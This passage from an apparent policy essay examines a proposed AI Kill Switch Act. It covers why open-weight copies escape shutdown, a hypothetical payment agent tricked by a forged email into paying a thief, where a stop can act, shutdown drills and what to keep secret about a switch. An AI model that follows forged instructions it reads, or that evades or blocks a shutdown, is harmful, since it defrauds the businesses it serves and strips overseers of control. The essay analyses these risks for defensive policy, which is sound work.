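None of these stops reaches every copy of an openly released model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The developer can close its own hosted service and remove the download, but it cannot stop the copies others have made. Stopping those would require finding every operator and getting each one to cooperate. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider how companies make weights available when it decides whom to cover, but a legal duty would not give a developer control over a downloaded copy. In August, Lieu argued for the bill by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the developer keeps private (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu,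 *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Feldgoise and colleagues write that before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify the result. In July 2026, nobody connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI until a week after it happened. During that week, even a Secretary of Homeland Security with full emergency powers would not have known which company to send the order to. Reliable identifiers for agents and early reports from operators would therefore do more than higher fines to make a kill switch work.

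### A payment agent

Harlow Tiles, a hypothetical wholesaler, uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on a rented server, consults a model hosted by a large developer, and uses a digital key to send instructions to Harlow's bank. One morning someone sends the agent a forged email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent has 40 bills from that supplier to pay, each for $5,000, and begins sending the money to the new account. An accountant notices and ends the agent's process at 10:03, after it has sent 12 instructions.

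| Payments | Amount | Where they are at 10:03 | What can still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $140,000 | On the agent's list | Ending the process |
| 5 | $25,000 | At the bank, in a batch due out at noon | A request to the bank before noon |
| 7 | $35,000 | In the new account | Nothing, though the bank can ask for the money back |

The process stopped immediately, but Harlow may still lose $60,000 if the accountant assumes the problem is solved and goes back to work. The five pending payments have to be cancelled separately, because the bank's software does not depend on the agent.

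The accountant should also cancel the key, because many servers automatically restart a program that has stopped. A restarted agent would continue down its list and might repeat a payment it had sent just before the stop, if the bank's confirmation had not yet arrived. A unique reference on each payment would let the bank reject the duplicate. Cancelling the key prevents both problems, but if Harlow's payroll program uses the same key, the staff will not get their wages.

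A stop at a higher level would do more harm. If the developer suspended Harlow's account, the agent that answers Harlow's customers would stop too. If the developer switched off the whole model, other companies would lose their agents, and the five payments would still leave the bank at noon. The bank is the most useful control point here, since it could hold the first payments to any changed account until a person confirmed the change. A stock exchange can likewise stop transactions directly by halting trading.

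The case also fits the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, because neither Harlow nor the developer intended to pay a thief. The bill's proportionality requirement should prevent Homeland Security from shutting down a model over $60,000. But in a larger incident, thousands of companies could have instructions in progress when the shutdown order arrived. The bill would require the developer to warn users where practicable, but the developer may not know which instructions the users' agents have already sent. Each company that runs agents needs its own list of unconfirmed actions, stored where the company can still read it after the agents have stopped.

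### Is a required switch worth having?

Lieu's best argument is that the government has already forced models offline without a law designed for it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu says the government was improvising with a blunt trade instrument that had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and he argues that procedures should be set before an emergency.

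This only partly answers critics who fear giving the government a new power. The bill would add a procedure without removing the old one, so a secretary who disliked the bill's limits could presumably still use export controls. Congress could fix this by making the new procedure the only one for AI emergencies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could use such a law quickly enough, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks officials are much more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseeable problems. The law could be abused because the same secretary would declare the incident, issue the order and hear the first appeal, and because the definition of lost control is loose enough to cover a company that the government wanted to punish for other reasons. California's higher standard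 of evidence would reduce this risk, as would making orders expire automatically after, say, seven days unless a judge extended them.

The dates do not support Reason's suggestion that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The text on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The sponsors used the incident to promote an existing bill, which helps explain why the bill fits the incident so badly.

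Disruption is a more practical worry. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the problem of continuity for businesses that depend on the models. Paul asked whether Kennedy's bill would require doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill would not require this of most doctors, because of its revenue threshold. But a hospital with no duties under the law would still lose any software that relied on a model the government stopped. Lieu's bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. Hospitals would still need a backup they had already tested, preferably one that does not use the same model.

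Thierer's most convincing objection is that companies would meet a low legal standard and stop there, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". A company could have a documented procedure, trained staff and a button, and still be unable to find every copy of its own model. OpenAI still needed ten days in July, despite having every reason to hurry. The objection supports requiring tests rather than having no requirement at all, because a company with no duty to maintain a switch may discover during an emergency that it has none.

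A serious shutdown test would resemble a fire drill. An outside verifier would choose the time and first have someone start a few harmless copies of the model in places the shutdown team didn't know about. The team would then have to stop everything, and the verifier would count what was still running after an hour. The verifier must be willing to report a failure, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, CalMatters reports. California's experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

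### What to publish about the switch

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, naming the company, the actions ordered and the reasons, but the bill does not require anyone to publish that report. It also does not require companies to publish the results of any tests they choose to run. Citizens might therefore learn of a shutdown only when a service stops working, and might never learn whether it was justified.

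Some secrecy is necessary because a kill switch is a target. Someone who learned how to trigger it could take down a service that millions of people use, and someone who learned how to block it could keep a harmful agent running. Companies and regulators should keep confidential the switch's credentials and network addresses, the exact signals that set off an alarm, and any unrepaired weaknesses. A company should also require two people to approve a broad stop, so that someone with one stolen password can't order it alone.

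Little of this applies to results. A company could publish the date of each test, the share of running copies it stopped, how long that took and whether it has fixed any failures. Within days of a real order, the government could publish which service it had stopped, what kind of incident it cited as grounds and when the order would end. A fuller account could follow once the weakness was fixed. A hospital choosing a model could use these figures to plan its backup, and an attacker would learn very little from them. A failed test is the hardest case, since announcing that a switch does not work could invite an attack. The company could report the failure to the regulator at once and to the public after a fixed period, so it could not keep the failure secret indefinitely by leaving it unrepaired.
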